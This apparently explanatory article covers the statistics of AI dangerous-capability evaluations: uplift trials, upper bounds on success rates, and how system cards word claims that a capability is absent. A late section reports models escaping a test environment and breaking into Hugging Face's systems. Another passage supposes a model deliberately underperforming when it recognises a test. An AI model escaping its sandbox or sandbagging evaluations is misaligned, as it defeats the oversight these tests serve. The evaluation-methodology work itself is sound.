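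Refusals could still distort trials of newer models. In an informal test described in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a question about processing clinical samples on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered it. This was only one question, but it shows why a null result with a refusing model applies to that model with its safeguards on, and is weak evidence of what someone could do by getting round the safeguards or switching to another model.

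Short deadlines can bias a trial in either direction. The wet-lab trial gave participants at most 156 hours in the laboratory. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) estimates that learning manual techniques without supervision takes weeks, and that learning to run a whole procedure or recognise common faults takes weeks to months. Many novices would therefore run out of time with or without a model, which pushes the result towards no difference. But if a model mainly saves time, a deadline can exaggerate its effect on success, because only the faster group finishes in time.

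Testing inexperienced users usually makes uplift look smaller than it would be for skilled ones. Everyone in the wet-lab trial took a four-hour course on using language models before randomisation, but Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have achieved more.

Zhang and colleagues' results give some idea of the size of this bias. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Novices using models beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 0.278 to 0.211, but that comparison is less reliable because a few participants had found the questions online.

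### Noisy grading and unsuitable tasks

Grading errors shrink a difference in success rates by a predictable amount if graders make them equally often in both groups:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is the share of real successes that graders recognise, and specificity is the share of failures they recognise. Suppose these are 90% and 95%, and a model doubles the true success rate from 5% to 10%. The graders will record success rates of about 9.3% without the model and 13.5% with it. The difference falls only from 5 points to about 4.3, but the ratio falls from 2 to less than 1.5, because failures wrongly recorded as successes make up much of the recorded total in both groups.

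Random error in a score, such as a mark out of ten, leaves the expected difference between groups unchanged but increases the spread of scores. If graders' errors account for half the variance, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to 0.35, and detecting it takes twice as many people. Noisy grading also makes it harder to rule out an effect as large as a margin set in points, but easier if the margin is set in standard deviations, because the effect shrinks in those units while the margin stays the same.

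Task difficulty can also hide an effect. A model that doubles the odds of success raises the success rate by 17 percentage points if half the comparison group succeeds without it, but by only 4.5 points if 5% do and 2.4 points if 95% do. The wet-lab trial had tasks near both extremes, since about 80% of participants passed the pipetting warm-up and more than 90% failed the full sequence. According to Active Site, the researchers deliberately made conditions very challenging.

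### Wrong advice in the wet-lab trial

A trial can also find no difference because the model gives bad advice, which is not a flaw in the trial but does change what the result means. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, published an analysis of the wet-lab participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models.

They started with the step in the cloning task where participants chose the right DNA fragments from a list and a suitable method for joining them. Everything later in the task depended on this choice. Participants could make it entirely on a computer, and a model with enough context should have been able to help. The trial had scored fragment selection as correct if a participant requested the right fragments, even if they also requested wrong ones. By that rule, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who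 requested materials were correct.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead scored what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong fragments and 4 more used the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Under the original scoring, only 12 of 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Under the new scoring, 31 people had an unworkable plan and only 17 failed with a workable one. Of those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. The rate would probably be lower if everyone had a workable plan, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

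If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The calculation is optimistic, but it suggests that poor advice could have hidden an uplift of up to about 14 percentage points on this task. The new counts cover only the model group, so they do not show whether people without models made the same mistakes less often.

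A model's errors can cancel out its help elsewhere, because wrong advice can be worse than none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions designed so that the AI's answer would be wrong. People with access to AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. The effect would be smaller on ordinary questions.

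According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models avoid several of the serious errors in the advice participants received and handle poorly written prompts much better. The models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

### Why computer-based tasks showed a large effect

In the same month as the wet-lab trial, Zhang and colleagues reported a large uplift with models of the same generation. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, typically did one coding or design task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

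Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The wet-lab trial's odds ratio for the full sequence was 0.78, with an interval of about 0.2 to 3.0. The two estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart on the log scale, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the difference in results. The models could already answer many of the written questions by themselves, so a novice could gain a lot by copying their answers, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, participants with a correct answer still had to carry out a long series of steps, and a mistake at any of them could make the work fail. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience of testing language models or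 writing prompts.

The only set of tasks without a gain, a virology design exercise, supports this explanation. The researchers gave the novices the published paper describing the method, but did not give it to the models. They think this turned a search for information into a reading exercise, leaving the models less to add. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to help, so the null result has several possible causes.

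### Positive controls

A **positive control** is a comparison that should show a difference if the study can detect one. In a misuse trial, it could be a third group with an expert tutor. None of the main trials of human users had such a group.

The wet-lab trial, the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, RAND's 2024 study, OpenAI's GPT-4 study and Amazon's trial varied only access to models, so none had a positive control. Ferrara's study had one, the copy trained to report changes, but no human users.

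Zhang and colleagues came closest among the human studies, because experts answered four of their question sets without AI. On two virology tests, the experts scored 0.222 and 0.310, while novices with only the internet scored 0.051 and 0.104, so the tests could detect expertise. However, the experts were not a randomised group and worked under different time limits.

An informative positive control for the wet-lab trial would have been a group given the correct fragments and method. If this group had done much better than the internet group, that would have shown that good advice could improve results on the task, and that the models' advice was probably the problem. If it had done no better, the obstacle would have been hands-on skill.

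### How long a null result stays valid

How long the null result holds depends on which explanation is right. If wrong advice was the obstacle, the result will no longer hold once models stop giving it. If hands-on skill was the obstacle, improving the written advice may not help much, and the result could hold for years. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* gives some support for this. It describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

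For the cloning task, the notebooks favour the second explanation. Jia and colleagues add that basic laboratory skills are easier to learn than critics suggest, but their article is not independent support for the reanalysis because Mak worked on both.

Findings about what language models cannot do tend to become outdated. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. They classed 44% as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were capability failures. Queen and Zou tested models rather than people using them, so their figures do not show how long a human trial's results stay valid. But most of the changes happened within 15 months of publication, and the wet-lab trial's data were already six months old when Hong and colleagues published them.

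A null result can also become outdated without a new model. METR points out that outsiders may need months to develop tools and techniques that make an existing model more useful. A developer that controls access to the model can tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows uplift, but not once people have downloaded the weights. A claim that an open-weight model gives no uplift therefore has to allow for tools that do not exist yet.

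Evaluators can check whether an old null result may be out of date without repeating the whole trial. They can give newer models the questions that the old ones got wrong and see whether the mistakes recur. Correct answers would remove one reason to expect the null result to hold, though they would not prove that novices now benefit.

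## Upper bounds when the model is tested without human users

A test that gives tasks directly to a model usually has no comparison group. The evaluator counts the model's successes and estimates how high its true success rate could be. If the model never succeeds, the estimated rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has about an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row.

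### No successes in n attempts

A model whose true success rate is p will fail n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. The **rule of three** approximates this bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

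Ten failures in ten trials are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and 100 failures in 100 trials with a rate of up to 3%. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no successes, and excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000. These are one-sided 95% bounds. A two-sided 95% interval, which some software reports instead, allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, which raises the bound after ten failures to 31%.

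The usual normal formula fails when the observed rate is zero, because it estimates the standard error from that rate and so gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval, and consider the exact method too cautious.

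Claiming that a model lacks a capability calls for some caution, which favors the exact bound over the Wilson bound. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.6%, but a model with that success rate would fail all 100 attempts about 7% of the time. The exact bound keeps this probability at 5%.

### Allowing a few successes

The 299-attempt test often fails models whose true success rate is below the 1% limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time, and a model would need a true rate of about 1 in 1,300 to pass 80% of the time. A longer test that allows a few successes would fail fewer of these models.

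The **Clopper-Pearson interval** extends the exact bound to this case. After k successes, the upper bound is the success rate at which a model would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer successes. For 100 attempts, the bound is 3.0% with no successes, 4.7% with one, 6.2% with two and 7.6% with three. The table shows how many attempts a test needs to exclude a success rate of 1%, and how often it would do so for two models whose true rates are below 1%.

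| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to exclude 1% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.5% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99% |

In each row, a model with a true rate of 1% passes at most 5% of the time, provided the evaluator chooses the row in advance. An evaluator who plans 299 attempts, sees one success, extends the test to 473 and continues down the table gives a dangerous model several chances to pass. If the evaluator can stop at any of the first four rows, a model with a true rate of 1% passes about 11% of the time.

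### Formal tests of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns these bounds into a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The exact version of the test rejects it at the 5% level when the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is below the threshold. For example, two successes in 100 attempts do not rule out a success rate of 5%, because a model with that rate would have two or fewer successes about 12% of the time.

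They also derive a sequential version, which lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt without inflating the error rate. It uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two success rates, one dangerous and one acceptable, and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. According to the paper, this version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

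With a dangerous rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.1%, each failure favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 1.009, and each success favours the dangerous rate by a factor of 10. The evaluator might report absence once the data favour the acceptable rate by 20 to 1, and stop with a warning once they favour the dangerous rate by 5 to 1. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts, and each success adds about 255 attempts to that requirement. This rule clears a model with a true rate of 1% about 4% of the time and one with a true rate of 0.1% about 89% of the time. Testing the model with the 0.1% rate takes about 365 attempts on average, roughly a quarter fewer than the 473-attempt fixed test in the table, which allows one success and has similar error rates.

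*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which considers such tests for automated driving, states that the two rates must both be on the cautious side of the acceptable threshold. Otherwise, a system that falls short of the threshold can pass too often. In the example, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 29% of the time, which is a serious error if 0.5% is already unacceptable.

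Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluations that test several capabilities. Suppose an evaluator tests ten capabilities and reports as absent each one that passes its test for absence. With the Bonferroni correction, excluding a success rate of 1% would take 528 failures for each capability instead of 299. Simes's method is less strict, but in its basic form it can show only that at least one of the ten is absent. An evaluator who claims absence only if all ten pass needs no correction, by the intersection-union principle.

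Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur audited eight public test suites, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers rather than what it is capable of. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model will give no harmful answers to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT suite about 73% of the time. Even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to exclude that rate, but seven of the eight are large enough to exclude a rate of 1%.

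### Repeated attempts at the same task

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Evaluators often collect many attempts by giving a model the same task repeatedly, but some tasks are much harder for it than others, so ten failures at one task may only show that this task is too hard.

The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures how similar attempts at the same task are, as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on problems that require reasoning and tools. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents doing simulated office work, reports a pilot value of 0.48 and therefore treats each task, not each attempt, as the independent unit.

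A common adjustment divides the number of attempts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per task. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the 300 attempts are independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 1.0%. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.30, the design effect is 3.7, which leaves the equivalent of 81 independent attempts and raises the bound to 3.6%. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the variation between tasks directly. One way to do that is with a beta-binomial model, which gives a bound of about 2.3%. With either method, the test no longer rules out a success rate of 1%.

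When every attempt fails, this problem is hard to see because the data contain no information about the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a different standard error for related questions. On real data it was up to three times the ordinary one, but it is zero when every score is zero. The evaluator therefore has to use a correlation estimated from similar tasks or count each task once. With 30 tasks, counting each once gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of such tasks that the model could solve within ten attempts.

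Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding attempts at the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each, if differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between attempts.

Whether variation between tasks matters depends on what the evaluator claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. An evaluator who claims only that the model fails these 30 tasks can ignore the variation between tasks. A claim that the model lacks a capability also covers tasks outside the test, so it needs the wider interval.

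Evaluators also have to say what counts as one attempt. In a test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. The published figures are not enough to calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Similarly, an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100.

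### Low rates over many attempts

An attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. After n failures in testing, the upper bound on this chance is:

upper bound over k attempts = 1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 100 failures, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is 26% if the attacker makes ten attempts and 78% if they make 50. The bound is always 95% for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did. To show that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures.

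This is the worst case if the model's failures come from tasks it can never do, since repeating them would not help. The attacker also needs the time and resources to make repeated attempts, and must be able to recognise a success. Both are easier with software that either works or does not than with laboratory work that takes weeks.

A threshold for the success rate on a single attempt can therefore be misleading. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses success in 10% of attempts as an illustrative threshold for a cyber capability. Excluding that rate takes 29 failures with no successes. But a model with a 5% success rate, which is below the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time.

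### Comparison with human experts

When evaluators compare a model's score with that of human experts instead of a fixed rate, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the gap has to include both:

standard error of the gap = √(model's standard error² + experts' standard error²)

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that in September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. If each score came from 100 independent answers, the difference of −4 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −16 to +8, so the model could be well below expert level or clearly above it.

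A claim that a model is "below expert level" requires the upper bound on the model's score minus the experts' score to be below zero. If the true gap were 4 points, a test would need about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of showing this. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question when the model and the experts answer the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then partly cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, about 700 questions would be enough.

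Adding questions to the test does not make up for having too few experts. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five experts has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many questions the test has. The evaluator also has to give the experts comparable time and tools, and say whether "expert level" means the average expert or the best.

### The inability argument

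These bounds apply to the tasks tested, but a safety decision concerns dangerous tasks that evaluators usually cannot run. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue from test results to conclusions about those dangerous tasks for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. This one is an **inability argument**, which holds that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards.

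The argument begins with the easiest ways the model could contribute to serious harm, such as raising a person without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model cannot do even that, more demanding kinds of harm are unlikely to be a concern. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, sets pass marks from the scores of people at each skill level, and shows that the model scores below them. Finally, the developer has to show that the evaluators drew out the model's abilities as fully as the threat requires, using good prompts, software tools and extra training, a process called elicitation.

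If the real task is at least as hard as the test task, any upper bound for the test task also applies to the real one, so using easier test tasks strengthens the argument. As with the 60% line on the troubleshooting test, we learn much less when a model passes an easy test than when it fails one. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* makes the same point.

Goemans and colleagues list ways their own argument could fail: developers have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, attackers may have private data that make the model more capable, and tests cannot cover kinds of attack nobody has thought of. They also stated their risk threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

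### Whether tests can set an upper bound at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model's success at a task proves it can do the task, but a failure is weak evidence that it cannot, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better method would have worked. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws in a set of software-security tasks. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

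A confidence interval does not protect against this, because running the first set-up thousands of times would only have narrowed the interval around 5%. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. When a trial records no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

The possibility of poor elicitation also limits how much reassurance repeated failures can give. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and a 20% chance that the test would miss it completely if it were there. Even after endless failures, the probability that the model has the capability falls only to about 17%. A model that deliberately underperformed when it recognised a test would have the same effect. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*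 (2024) finds a similar pattern in a theoretical model, where estimates of an AI system's capability become far too low once that capability exceeds the level the tests can detect well.

But this is a reason to measure the quality of elicitation, not to dismiss every failure as evidence. Kaur proposes running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability, as a positive control for tests without users. In one illustration, a testing campaign succeeds 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% with an acceptable one. One failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of 9 in favour of the acceptable model, and two independent failures shift them by a factor of 81. The evidence would be much weaker if the new model responded to the procedure differently from the reference model.

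The two positions also overlap. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse, because evaluators only need to draw out the capability better than attackers can. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They could plausibly do better than amateurs, but this is much less plausible against a well-funded state, and their advantage largely disappears if anyone can download the model. Goemans and colleagues likewise ask for less elicitation when the attackers are less sophisticated.

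A well-run test can therefore support the limited claim that a stated class of attackers is unlikely to get the capability from this model with currently known methods. It cannot establish the most that the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important capabilities or threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* also argues that developers draw out too little of their models' ability and seldom explain why their results imply safety.

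The inability argument has since become harder to use because models no longer fail the easier tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly reached the top of the public biology benchmarks that developers cite most often. In cybersecurity, CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. CSIS also describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Evaluators who still want to argue from inability have to use tasks closer to the real danger. Those tasks take longer to build and run, which makes the hundreds of attempts needed for a low upper bound much more expensive.

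## How developers' system cards state that a capability is absent

A developer usually condenses its evidence about a dangerous capability into a sentence or two of the system card, and sentences that sound alike can mean very different things. In the invented trial, 10 of 100 people succeeded with only the internet and 15 of 100 succeeded with the model, and the margin was 10 percentage points. The evaluators could truthfully write any of these sentences:

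- "We found no significant uplift." The p-value was 0.14.
- "Uplift was below our threshold." The observed uplift was 5 points and the threshold was 10.
- "Meaningful uplift is unlikely." If every size of uplift was equally plausible beforehand, there is now about a 14% chance that the true uplift is 10 points or more.
- "We cannot rule out meaningful uplift." The 95% interval extends to 14 points.

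A reader might release the model after reading only the first sentence but hold it back after reading only the last. Of the common claims, only "we ruled out meaningful uplift" would be false.

### What the common phrases mean

| Wording | Null hypothesis it implies | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "No significant uplift" | The model gives no uplift | Any non-significant result, however small the trial |
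| "Does not cross the threshold" | Unclear | An upper bound below a threshold fixed in advance |
| "Limited" or "at most mild" uplift | Uplift is at least the margin | An upper bound below a stated margin |
| "Unlikely" | None, because it describes a probability | A starting probability and a calculation of how far the data shift it |
| "Cannot rule out" | Uplift is at least the margin | An upper bound at or above the margin |
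| "Ruled out" | Uplift is at least the margin | An upper bound below the margin, from a test that could have detected uplift |

A developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift" from a study that was too small to detect any. With two people in each group, Fisher's exact test can never reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, since even two successes against none gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. "Cannot rule out" is true of any model that nobody has tested, so it is informative about a model only if the test was large enough to rule out the capability in a harmless one.

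"Does not cross the threshold" is harder to interpret, because a developer may be comparing the threshold with either its best estimate or the upper bound. Using the best estimate is much more lenient. In a trial with 100 people in each group and a base rate of 10%, the best estimate for a model with a true uplift of 12 points would fall below a 10-point threshold about 35% of the time.

A dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, partly involves this kind of uncertainty. Anthropic judged that the model did not trigger a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold were a twofold speedup, for instance, the central estimate would be just below it and the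 upper estimate well above it.

A developer can also report that a model does not cross a threshold even though the model could give meaningful and dangerous help. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

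Verbal grades of risk have a similar problem, although they can show a loss of confidence that a pass-or-fail verdict might not. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Claims that depend on another model

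Some claims that a capability is absent rely on a comparison with another model. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. If Mythos 5 lacks the capability and the tests measure the relevant abilities, a weaker model should lack it too. But any error in the judgement about Mythos 5 carries over to the judgement about Sonnet 5.

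The argument is weaker when the two models are about equal. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5's research abilities "comparable" to those of Mythos 5. This supports a claim that the capability is absent only if "comparable" means that Opus 5 is better by no more than some margin. Anthropic also gave the more direct reason that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research staff.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports "mixed changes" from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities. The model scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, on a virology test where experts score 21.6%. It also improved on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

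These results are consistent with SecureBio's wording, but they would not rule out a moderate improvement. On a test of 300 questions, the difference between two models that each score around 60% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or about 3 if their answers to the same questions have a correlation of 0.5. With an observed gain of 3 points, the true gain on similar questions could be as large as 8 to 10 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high as the experts, so a finding of little change does not mean that the capability is low.

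### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's wording has changed as its models have improved. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it decided to "treat" the product as High for biological and chemical risk, while stating that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help. In practice, OpenAI presumed danger and did not count the lack of proof in the product's favour.

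OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again describes OpenAI as "treating" the models as High in cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", based on test results and expert assessments from the previous few days. By November, it had determined that both GPT-6.2 models "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

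"Treat as High" and "meets High" may lead to the same safeguards, but only "meets High" is a finding that the model has the capability. A model treated as High may lack it, and a later test could reverse the classification without contradicting anything OpenAI had said. OpenAI made both a positive and a negative finding about AI self-improvement in November, when it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach" it.

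Google uses intermediate levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a framework covering weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level above it. Readers learn more from this than from "not reached", because it places the model between two levels.

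Google has since extended the idea with Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for similar levels at other developers. It points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though it had judged that the models fell short of CB-2. If that judgment was mistaken, the error would do less harm because the safeguards did not depend on it.

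Even with more levels, a developer still has to decide whether to compare each level with an estimate of the model's capability or with an upper bound on it, and a model near a boundary can land on either side by chance.

### Recent claims side by side

The next table lists several claims with the evidence for each. Two come from studies discussed in earlier sections, OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues.

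| Model and capability | Evidence | Compared with | Cut-off stated in advance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: finding information on biological threats | 100 people | Internet only | None for the size of uplift | "At most a mild uplift" |
| Claude Opus 4: planning to acquire biological weapons | 8 to 10 people per group | Internet only | 2.8 and 5 times | Could not rule out a need for stricter safeguards |
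| Amazon's model: planning attacks in four domains | 527 people | Internet only | A gain of 10% of the scale, and significance | Material uplift in one domain |
| Claude Mythos 5.2: novel biological and chemical weapons | Two scenarios with 16 participants each | Earlier models and estimates of work without the model | No triggering score given | CB-2 not crossed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: thinking of novel biological threats | 2 experts | None stated | None stated | "Shows weakness" |
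| GPT-6.2 Astra: biological knowledge | 5 sets of questions | Experts and earlier models | Not a threshold test | No "distinct step change" |

The older studies compare people who use a model with people who don't. The three claims about late-2026 models rely on specialists' judgements or on tests of the model alone, so it is harder to set an equivalence margin for them. In 2025, Meta described tests of Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks but published no results.

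### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic chose not to claim that a capability was absent in Claude Opus 4, although its results could have supported the claim. The uplift in the company's planning trial was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times it had published as acceptable. A developer relying on the best estimate would have reported that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic wrote instead that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Its evidence included the trial and, according to a summary of the card's section on these weapons, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and several other tests. Anthropic later called the stricter safeguards a "precautionary decision" that it made because performance on its evaluations had improved.

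Presuming instead that the model gives no uplift would have led to much the same conclusion. A superiority test would have found uplift, because the 38-point difference between the Opus 4 and internet-only groups is statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, whether the published spreads of 11 to 13 points are standard deviations or standard errors.

The meaning of the spreads matters a great deal for Claude Sonnet 4, because its gain over the internet was only 17 points and Anthropic released it without the stricter safeguards.

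| If the published spreads are | Sonnet 4's gain | Upper end of the 95% interval | Is an uplift of 2.8 times excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Significant | About 2.5 times | Yes |
| Standard errors | Not significant | About 5 times | No |

On the second reading, an evaluator could have written "no significant uplift" about a result compatible with nearly twice the acceptable multiple. Anthropic did not rely on this trial alone, and Sonnet 4 was clearly the weaker model. But the example shows that a claim of absence can depend heavily on how a plus-or-minus figure is labelled.

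### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic applied a much vaguer threshold, CB-2, in its November 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.2. A model crosses CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team a substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. No trial can measure that directly. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, specialists therefore used the model on two open-ended research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, and graders assessed their reports.

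Some of the results suggest that the model helped a lot. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or two ordinary working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the work roughly seven times as fast, if the graders assumed the same number of people. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario.

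These figures are estimates of a baseline, though, and no similar teams attempted the same work without the model to measure it. Participants who relied on a tool for two days may misjudge how they would have managed without it. In the METR trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took longer with AI, so impressions of speed need to be checked against a comparison group.

However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only shallowly relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. It concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic therefore judged that the model could speed up experts but not replace them, and that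 it had not crossed CB-2.

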